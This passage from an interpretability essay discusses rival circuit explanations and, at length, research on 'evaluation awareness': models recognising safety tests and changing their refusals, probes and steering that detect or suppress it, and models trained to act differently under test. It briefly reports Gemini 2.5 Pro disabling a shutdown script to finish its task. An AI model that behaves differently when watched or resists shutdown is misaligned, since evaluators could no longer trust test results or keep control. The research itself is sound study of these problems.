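A single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when only one of them is 1, and 1.4 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.0. The rest of the circuit rules out some readings, but usually more than one remains.

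In the other direction, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that even one network and one algorithm can have more than one map between them.

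The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The table gives the median for networks with two and with five neurons per hidden layer, excluding networks for which the search found none.

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first, then its meaning | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first, then its location | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and less than 2 per cent had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of neurons. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

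The circuit counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one extra connection, and the test required only that a circuit give the right answers on its own. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the whole model, would probably eliminate many of these circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test. However, XOR has only four inputs apart from the noise added in training, so there are few different swaps to try.

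Training a network on more tasks may leave fewer competing explanations of how it works. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no detectable change with more gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, but they are also far larger, and nobody can list all the explanations of a language model to find out whether the number of tasks or the model's size has the stronger effect.

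### Settling for a class of explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations may fit the same evidence. Sometimes there is too little evidence to decide between them, and the remedy is to accept only a narrower range of explanations. The network may also contain several routes that could each produce the behaviour, which calls for more targeted interventions. In that case the rival circuits may all be real, and it is a mistake to call one of them "the" circuit.

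If some ambiguity remains, Joshi and colleagues recommend working out which conclusions it affects. A quantity is identifiable up to a class of explanations if it has the same value for every explanation within a class but different values for different classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct explanation, but not which explanation in that class is correct.

Suppose one autoencoder describes a film review by its sentiment $u$ and its topic $v$, and another uses the mixtures $p = u + v$ and $q = u - v$. Both contain the same information and reconstruct the activations equally well. Either description is enough to classify reviews as positive or negative, because $u$ is positive exactly when $p + q$ is. But someone who wants to edit the sentiment alone needs the first description, because raising $p$ by 1 while keeping $q$ fixed raises both sentiment and topic by 0.5.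 Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may fall between these two cases, since it may be enough to know which group of coordinates carries a set of related concepts.

This approach also shows what further data would help. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of reviews, more reviews of the same kind can't separate them, but pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment can. However, the approach's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data vary. Researchers can seldom check these assumptions for a real language model, because no one has a list of the concepts that vary in its training text.

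A pragmatist might reply that none of this is necessary if a method works. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail on the real goal. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the inputs changed. This answer seems right for safety work, where the most important inputs are often untested, but the pragmatist has the better case for a one-off task with familiar inputs.

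### Preferring the better explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or explains more. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this approach to interpretability. They begin with two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. To help choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy on the data at hand, success on new data, simplicity, and unification (explaining many observations together).

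One virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of the explanation $E$. No small edit to such an explanation improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

For example, the invented model that adds without carrying got 90 of 100 two-digit sums right. Three explanations fit those results, and we can score them in bits. The first assumes that the model gets 10 per cent of sums wrong, with every wrong total equally likely. The second lists the ten errors, using about 20 bits for each. The third says that the model adds without carrying, which we guess adds 30 bits to the description.

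| Explanation | Fit to the data | Added complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds, with random slips | −122 | 0 | −122 |
| It adds, with ten listed exceptions | 0 | 205 | −205 |
| It adds without carrying | 0 | 30 | −30 |

The third explanation is easily the best. For the erratic model, whose ten errors have no pattern, the third explanation would contradict the data, and "random slips" would be a better explanation than the list. This matches what most people would say about the two models. It also shows why the explanation that fits best isn't always the best one, a point Geiger and colleagues make about networks that follow an algorithm except for an occasional mistake.

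But $k$ depends on the language of the description. If a language had a short word for those ten exceptions, the list would be preferred, just as a language with "grue" as a basic word would change the laws in the best-system account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. Counting parts instead doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and ask why a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron.

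The simplest account of a trained network is not always the true one. For example, the smaller circuit for the names task leaves out backup heads that the full model can use. However, Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn compressible solutions, which would make simplicity a useful, if not reliable, guide.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising method is the compact proof, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the model on every possible input gives an exact figure but a very long proof. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which calculations to skip, and a wrong one weakens the guarantee. The method therefore tests accuracy and simplicity together, measuring simplicity by the amount of computation. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger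 models.

### Whether there has to be one true decomposition

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and they give feature splitting as an example. A small sparse autoencoder might find one feature for punctuation, while a larger one finds separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers have no principled way to decide which set of features is correct, and many regard this as a defect of the method.

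Williams and colleagues suggest that being able to decompose a network in several ways may not be a defect. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the true division of life, and different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. They judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, treat unwanted splitting as a problem to solve. They report that it goes away when researchers choose the autoencoder that gives the shortest total description of the activations instead of the one with the fewest active features.

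Williams and colleagues are more convincing about features like these, because a feature for punctuation and a feature for commas can both be real. An engineer who wants a model to use fewer commas needs the comma feature, and the shortest description of all the activations might not include it.

Pluralism helps less with the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they deliberately kept the purpose and the type of simplification the same so that the explanations couldn't be answers to different questions. "This neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" are at the same level and can't both be true of the neuron in the example. If it computes OR, activations of 0.6 and 1.4 both mean 1, so replacing one with the other shouldn't affect the output. If it computes AND, they mean different things, so the replacement should affect the output for at least some inputs.

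Some rival explanations may even predict the same result for every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Physicists use whichever makes a calculation easier.

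## A case in full: does recognising a test make models behave more safely?

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will treat real users. The prediction can fail if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", which needn't imply consciousness.

Suppose a model recognises 40 per cent of the prompts in a test as test prompts. It refuses 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest, so it refuses 72 per cent overall. If recognition causes the extra refusals, and the model never mistakes a real request for a test, it will refuse only 60 per cent of the same requests from real users. But crude, obviously harmful prompts may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. If that explains the whole gap, recognition has no effect on refusals, and the model will still refuse 72 per cent.

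The question already affects how people use safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often described its situation as a test.

### Recognition and refusal go together

Needham and colleagues (2025) had frontier models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Open models do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them in the same way and found that 24 beat chance, with the best scoring 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size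 added only about 0.07.

A model that can classify a transcript when asked may not notice a test unprompted. Researchers therefore also look for statements such as "the user might be testing me" in the reasoning that many models write before answering. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) did this for open models on safety benchmarks. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about 3 to 6 per cent of their runs contained such a statement, and that those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

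Even if the statements caused the whole 18-point difference, they could raise the average refusal rate by only about 1 point, because 6 per cent of 18 is 1.08. Stated awareness at these rates can't distort a score much by itself, but it is more common in some models, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The prompt is an obvious common cause of mentioning a test and refusing, since the prompts that lead models to mention a test are often ones they would refuse anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. They distinguished the model's statements about a test of capability, such as following instructions, from those about a test of safety, such as keeping to ethical limits.

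| Statement in the reasoning | Refusals, all runs pooled | Refusals, each prompt weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Test of capability | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Test of safety | 79.8% | 73.6% |

Weighting prompts equally reduces the gap between the first and last rows from 45 points to 35, so differences between prompts account for some of the gap. They may account for more, because not every prompt produced every kind of statement. "Awareness" also seems too broad a label, since refusals in the table went up far more with one kind of statement than with the other.

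### What the probes respond to

Probes might detect awareness that doesn't show in a model's output. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B that separated test prompts from real ones. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggested that the model already represents them as artificial.

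But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, that real users rarely use. Devbunova trained two probes to separate format from context in Llama-3.1-8B. She trained the first in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. For the second, she included prompts in both formats under each label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

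| Probe | Benchmark questions | Free-form lines from a dialogue test | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Both formats | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output.

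Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but it may instead have learned to tell the datasets apart by subject matter, because all the user messages came from one collection of chats and all the test prompts came from other datasets. Neither probe classified prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, although those are the kind of prompts on which a safety evaluator would most want to detect awareness.

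Nayan and colleagues found further signs of a signal beyond format. Rewording the prompts made one model worse at telling tests from deployment, and its accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The activations evidently still carried information that the model's answers didn't reflect. This information could again be about the prompts' subject, which rewording preserves.

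Which models count as more aware also depends on the measure. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. For instance, a model's skill at classifying transcripts didn't predict how well a probe worked on it (−0.11). In the one significant correlation, models that classified transcripts better were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed (−0.79). A claim that "awareness" causes safer behaviour is therefore vague until someone specifies which of these variables would have to change.

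In six models, Heidari and colleagues compared probe readings on each prompt with how clearly the model stated that it was in a test. The probes separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but the correlation between their readings and stated awareness was below 0.19. In four models, random directions did as well or better. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, so there was little to predict. Yet in the models they steered, moving activations along the probes' directions increased stated awareness by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The directions could therefore affect stated awareness under steering without explaining when it appeared in unsteered models.

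To check methods for detecting unstated awareness, researchers need a model whose awareness they can observe in some other way. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, and not to discuss the test in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced use of the symbol to below 1 per cent. The team then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using three kinds of method. The best version of each had a median AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.72 across four benchmarks. The symbol mostly appeared in response to exam-like questions and not suspicious requests, so the experiment covers only one kind of awareness.

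Without a reliable detector, it is hard to interpret a fall in how often a model says it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent. Counting only the spontaneous mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware of being tested.

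### Changing what a model says or recognises

The simplest experiment is to tell a model whether it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. Average compliance was 18.0 per cent for the original requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation real therefore lowered compliance, though it should have raised it if recognising a test made these models cautious. Both added sentences may have made the request seem more serious, so the differences in compliance may not come only from whether the models thought they were being tested.

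Recognition could also make a model less cautious, if nothing real seems to be at stake. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B flatly refused 16.5 per cent of requests with realistic details but only 10.7 per cent of matching hypothetical ones. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers rather than in clear compliance.

Zhuang and Aranguri intervened on Qwen3-32B's reasoning. For each of 52 prompts, they took a run in which the model had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a statement about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. The model refused 21.9 percentage points more often after a statement about testing its ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. In most other pairings of a safety statement with a capability statement, the model also refused more often after the safety statement.

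This is good evidence that the wording of such statements can affect refusals. It is weaker evidence about the effect of recognising a test, because mentioning the ability to refuse might affect refusals even without a test. Zhuang and Aranguri limit their causal claim to the contrast between the two kinds of statement.

Removing statements has given mixed results. In Kimi K2.5, Aranguri and Bloom found that the statement itself caused the change in compliance. Zhuang and Aranguri couldn't run this test cleanly on Qwen3-32B because, when they restarted its reasoning just before the statement, the model wrote another of the same kind 66 per cent of the time. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that adding or removing statements had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

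Some models behave differently in tests even when they don't mention being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. UK AISI's *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* treats extra type hints in such models as a sign of awareness, and compares them with statements in the reasoning to estimate how much awareness goes unstated. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed all detected statements of awareness from a similar model and still found a gap of 7.0 percentage points between test-like and deployment-like prompts. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points. Researchers had trained these models to behave differently in tests, so the results show that behaviour can depend on unstated awareness, but don't show how often it does in ordinary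 models.

Steering can change a model's awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states it. When Hua and colleagues steered their model to act as if it were deployed, it wrote fewer type hints, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering to lower the rate of stated awareness in QwQ-32B from 17.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent, or raise it to 57.9 per cent.

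The effects on safety differed between models. In clearly hypothetical scenarios, steering towards awareness made models carry out more harmful tasks. In realistic ones, some models also complied more when Abdelnabi and Salem steered them towards awareness, but Qwen3-32B complied about twice as often when they steered it away. Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "evaluation" made it less safe and steering it towards "deployment" made it safer, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

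Anthropic's results fit the usual worry better. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less and misbehave more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from a later Anthropic system card. Inhibiting one awareness direction reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random directions and other awareness directions had much smaller effects on both.

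The results may conflict partly because steering changes which kind of test a model recognises. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness, the share of its statements that concerned only capability rose from 28.9 to 57.0 per cent, and the share that concerned only safety fell from 43.9 to 19.4 per cent. The model complied more often after capability statements, so refusals could fall even as overall awareness rose.

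### Mediated and direct effects

Even where steering reduces both awareness and refusals, the fall in refusals may not come from the fall in awareness. A direction for "suspicious content" could make a model more careful whether or not it recognises a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, distinguish three routes from an edit to a refusal:

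```
          +--> stated awareness -----------+
          |                                |
edit -----+--> unstated awareness ---------+--> refusal
          |                                |
          +--> push along a refusal -------+
               direction
```

The first two routes go through awareness, while the third bypasses it. If steering uses the third route, it is fat-handed, meaning that it breaks the condition that an intervention on awareness may affect refusals only through awareness.

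Feng and colleagues found signs of this when they applied ordinary steering to QwQ-32B on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require tools. Refusals fell from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent, but stated awareness fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent, a statistically insignificant change. A more targeted edit reduced refusals to a similar 22.3 per cent and stated awareness to 1.5 per cent. Stated awareness therefore can't explain the effect of steering on refusals, though unstated awareness still might.

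For the targeted edit, Feng and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose activity differed between sentences in which a model said it was in a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Editing 5,000 of the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons in this way cut the rate of stated awareness to at most 1.4 per cent, from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent depending on the model and benchmark. Editing random neurons had little effect. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following did not fall much, so the edit doesn't seem to have worked by damaging the model.

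In QwQ-32B, refusals fell too. To measure the third route, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit but preserved the part of each layer's output that lay along a refusal direction. Let $\rho_A$ be the refusal rate without an edit, $\rho_B$ the rate with the full edit, and $\rho_C$ the rate with the refusal part preserved. Then

$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

With 10,000 neurons and 440 harmful requests from the benchmark SorryBench, the three rates were 59.7, 54.0 and 57.3 per cent. Of the total fall of 5.7 points, 2.4 points remained when the refusal part was intact, and the other 3.3 points, or 57 per cent, came from changing it. Across edits of different sizes, changing the refusal part accounted for between 48 and 57 per cent of the fall.

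Feng and colleagues divided the remainder according to whether the unedited model had stated awareness on that run. Runs with a statement accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the total fall, and the margins of error included zero. That share was bound to be small, since only about 8 per cent of runs contained a statement. But in the example above, refusals fell by roughly the same amount, 2 to 3 points, in runs with and without a statement, which suggests that losing the statement made little difference.

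Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues selected questions on which the model stated no awareness either before or after the edit. Editing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while editing random neurons lowered them to 54.5 per cent. The removal of stated awareness can't explain the larger fall, because the model hadn't stated any on these questions before the edit.

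The other 39 to 47 per cent of the total fall is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, because it also includes any other internal change that affects refusals. The edit did lower the reading of an awareness probe. But when Feng and colleagues applied the largest edit to prompts alone, before any reasoning, editing random neurons instead lowered the reading about half as much. Devbunova's concern that such readings may track something other than awareness also applies to this probe.

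The share that runs through the refusal direction can also be interpreted in two ways. Recognising a test may activate these neurons, which then push the model towards refusing. In that case, the push is part of how awareness causes refusals, and the third route isn't a bypass. Or the neurons may respond to something suspicious in the request and separately produce both the statement and the refusal. Holding the neurons fixed would reduce refusals in either case, so to tell the two apart, a researcher could keep the request the same, change only whether the model takes it for a test, and see whether the neurons' push towards refusal changes.

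There is good evidence that in QwQ-32B, some of the neurons behind statements of awareness also support refusal, and that the statements themselves contribute little to refusal. It is still unclear whether recognising a test contributes. Other models may differ, since these statements seem to matter more in Kimi K2.5.

### How training changes stated awareness

OLMo 3's developers released versions from each stage of training, so researchers can see when stated awareness appears. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models share a base model and training data, but the later one, OLMo 3.1, had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Aranguri and Bloom found that OLMo 3.1 stated awareness nearly twice as often. The extra training is the likely cause, because so little else differs between the models.

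*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracks how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test on 444 safety prompts. The rate was only about 1.2 per cent at the end of pretraining. It was much higher after fine-tuning on example answers, probably because the model learned to imitate them. In a sample of the examples for safety prompts, 21 per cent mentioned a test. The model's rate fell after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

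Feng and colleagues also found much more stated awareness after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, along with more neurons that distinguished statements of awareness from other reasoning. They suggest that the model may learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward. Heidari and colleagues found that signs of awareness rose at this stage from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of answers in the 32-billion-weight model, but only from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in the 7-billion-weight one. Neither study found the sharp fall after the previous stage, training on pairs of answers, perhaps because they used different prompts and judges.

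Safety scores from different points in training are harder to compare if the model's stated awareness of being tested increases. On questions where OLMo 3.1 mentioned a test in some runs but not in others, the difference in refusals between those runs seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, though it varied widely. If the overall refusal rate rises over the same period, the model may have become safer with all users, or it may recognise more of the test prompts. A developer could try to find out by using requests that the model doesn't take for tests, but to identify such requests, it isn't enough to check that the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test.

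## When a regularity is enough

A developer who doesn't know which prompts a model takes for tests has a refusal rate but no firm idea of what produces it. We can put the case for demanding causal evidence in four premises:

1. People use evaluations and features to judge how a model will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. A regularity carries over to new conditions only if whatever sustains it is still present there.
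3. Observation alone doesn't reveal what sustains it.
4. Interventions do.

So such judgements need interventions. For example, in the refusal test with only bluntly worded requests, harm and blunt wording explain the 95 refusals equally well. Rewording the requests without changing the harm would distinguish between the two explanations.

Strictly, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be other ways to find out what sustains a pattern. Reynolds lists four sources of support for extending a result: a sample of the new cases, deliberate variation of features that might matter, background knowledge, and replication, for instance with another system or in another period. Of these, only deliberate variation has to involve intervention.

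### Predictions within familiar conditions

People often rely on evaluation results in conditions that were not tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that deployers tend to treat a good benchmark score as a sign that an agent is ready for real use. But sometimes the conditions of use are close to those of the test. Suppose a company runs a probe over the requests to its chatbot and checks the results against a random sample labelled by hand. If next week's requests come from the same users through the same app, the company can expect similar accuracy, whether the probe detects harm or only blunt wording. It can check this by labelling a new sample every week.

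But monitoring can change the requests it monitors. Suppose the probe catches 95 per cent of blunt harmful requests and 30 per cent of polite ones. While 80 per cent of harmful requests are blunt, it catches 82 per cent overall. Once users learn that politeness works and only 20 per cent are blunt, it catches 43 per cent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that users' inputs may depend on the model's responses and the design of the interface, so past conversations can't by themselves show what later ones will be like. A weekly sample would reveal this drop. That may be soon enough for spam, but not for requests where one answer could do great harm.

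### Prediction without known causes

Insurers predict well without knowing causes. Papineau imagines that a genetic factor causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would then not prevent cancer, but smoking, like the barometer, would still be a good predictor, and an insurer could use it to set premiums.

The insurer's predictions can also become unreliable if people's reasons for smoking change. If the insurer offers a discount for quitting, some people with the genetic factor will quit, and the risk among non-smokers will rise above its prediction. Predicting a model's behaviour from the average of other models, as Blandfort and Pawar did, carries a similar risk if a developer then trains the model to do well on the same tests.

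It is also slightly too strong to claim that a regularity carries over only if its original support does. A model that refuses English requests because of their blunt words might refuse Somali ones because it doesn't understand them, and the regularity would then hold in both languages by luck. The premise should be that without the original support, or a known substitute, nobody has good reason to expect the regularity to continue.

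A regularity that has survived many changes gives some reason to expect it will survive others. If a model refuses harmful requests in ten languages, in polite and blunt wording, and inside and outside stories, no single word or format can be responsible for the refusals. Hollinsworth and colleagues offered similar evidence when their probes also worked on lies about hidden goals. But a change only helps if it distinguishes between rival explanations. Another thousand blunt requests would add almost nothing, and even testing in ten languages wouldn't help if the model recognised every prompt as a test.

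For behavioural tests, anyone who raises this objection already accepts much of the argument. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt is intervening on it, and even the response to a user's prompt shows what that exact prompt causes. Observing and intervening differ much more for activations, because the only way to vary them independently of the prompt is to edit them.

Observation can sometimes reveal causes even there. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse, $R$, depends on how harmful a request is, $H$, and how strict the operator's instructions are, $O$, and that these two vary independently:

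$$R = H + O$$

We could rewrite this as if the refusal came first:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}R + K, \qquad O = \tfrac{1}{2}R - K, \qquad \text{where } K = \tfrac{1}{2}(H - O)$$

Both versions fit every measurement. But in the second, the parts that $R$ doesn't account for are $K$ and $-K$, which can't vary independently. Papineau takes the causal order to be the one in which these leftover parts are independent. His example is that if anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure, then both cause it.

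This inference assumes that the data include every common cause. Papineau notes that if social class produced both anxiety and high blood pressure, the correlations could be the same even if anxiety had no effect. In the refusal test, the missing common cause could be the author's habit of writing harmful requests bluntly. So observation can reveal what sustains a regularity, but only with an assumption that observing the same variables can't check.

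Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, picking them up or weighing them, however carefully, won't distinguish them, but testing them with a magnet will.

### Interventions and the problem of induction

An intervention also produces a pattern over finitely many cases. Suppose a researcher ablates a refusal direction on 1,000 prompts and the refusal rate falls by 52 percentage points. She has observed that refusals fell when she made this edit to this model on these prompts. To conclude that they will also fall on new prompts, she has to extrapolate, just as she would from a benchmark score.

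Hume argued that nothing can justify such a step. In the usual reconstruction, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logic can't guarantee that the next case will resemble the earlier ones, because we can suppose that it won't without contradiction. Experience supports the prediction only if we assume that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. But this assumption is a claim about unobserved cases, so if we defend it by saying that nature has been uniform so far, we assume what we set out to prove.

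Philosophers disagree about whether a richer view of causation helps with the problem of induction. D. M. Armstrong held that scepticism about induction is inevitable if laws of nature are only uniformities. Peter Millican thinks the problem also challenges most theories that treat causation as more than regularity. Millican seems right here, because even if the direction has a real power to produce refusals, the researcher still has to assume that it will have this power tomorrow. Hume thought that people make such inferences by instinct and couldn't survive without them.

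The problem applies to every prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer benchmark scores to interventions. But it does undermine the idea that an intervention turns a local result into a general one. An intervention can rule out a common cause in the runs where someone performs it, which the same number of passive observations usually can't, but it doesn't show how far the effect extends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single trial as informative about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. AI systems change quickly, and people may use them in settings very different from the study's.

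### Carrying an effect to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when an experimental result in one population licenses a conclusion about another. They call this transportability. Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the population of New York is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

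$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome, $z$ an age group, and the star marks New York. In words, we take the age-specific results from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages.

The same calculation works for an edit to a model. Suppose ablating the direction lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on blunt requests and by 20 on polite ones. In a test where 80 per cent of requests are blunt, the average effect is 52 points. If 25 per cent of users' requests are blunt, the expected effect is $0.25 \times 60 + 0.75 \times 20 = 30$ points.

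But reweighting can also introduce an error. In a variation on the example, the researchers don't know people's ages and instead record their language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the estimate needs adjusting, but if they are the same age and acquire the skill earlier, reweighting by proficiency would make a correct estimate wrong.

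Suppose that, for the edited model, the researcher recorded only the length of each prompt, and that the effect was smaller on long prompts because more of them were polite. If users' prompts are longer than those in the test, their length alone doesn't show whether the estimate of 52 should change. It should come down if users are more polite, but stay at 52 if they are as blunt as the test's author and the prompts are longer only because the app adds a standard notice that has no effect on the model.

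Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. They then use a set of rules to determine whether the effect can be calculated for the new setting, and from which data. The estimate of 30 is valid if the users' wording is marked but the model's response to a given wording is not. If the company has also fine-tuned the model since the experiment, the response must be marked too, and the old result may no longer be usable. If every variable is marked, researchers have to start again in the new setting.

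The method doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because leaving out a marker assumes that something stays the same. But it lets other people see that assumption and dispute it. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because visible assumptions can be disputed. An intervention alone is therefore not enough to support a judgement about untested conditions. The researcher also needs reason to believe that the relevant part of the model, and its response to the relevant inputs, will be the same there.

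### Judging methods by tasks

A researcher might reasonably skip all this and find out which methods work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called a pragmatic approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly. A proxy task is good if success on it would lead researchers to believe they had made progress towards the goal.

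The main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but it rose to about 8 per cent when the auditors steered against the model's recognition of tests. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised tests to discover that the 0 per cent figure was misleading. The 8 per cent figure is less secure, since the steering may also have affected the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to test recognition.

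The pragmatists also accept causal evidence. In another of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, so the researchers tried an intervention that took very little effort. They stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

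In the refusal example, a pragmatist could have colleagues write harmful and harmless requests in new styles and languages, then see which method best predicts the model's refusals. If asking the model worked better than a probe, the pragmatist would ask the model. Joshi and colleagues would again ask which rival explanations that success rules out. They point to edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They would accept matched requests that separate harm from wording, together with interventions on the activations and a stated range of conditions in which the result should hold.

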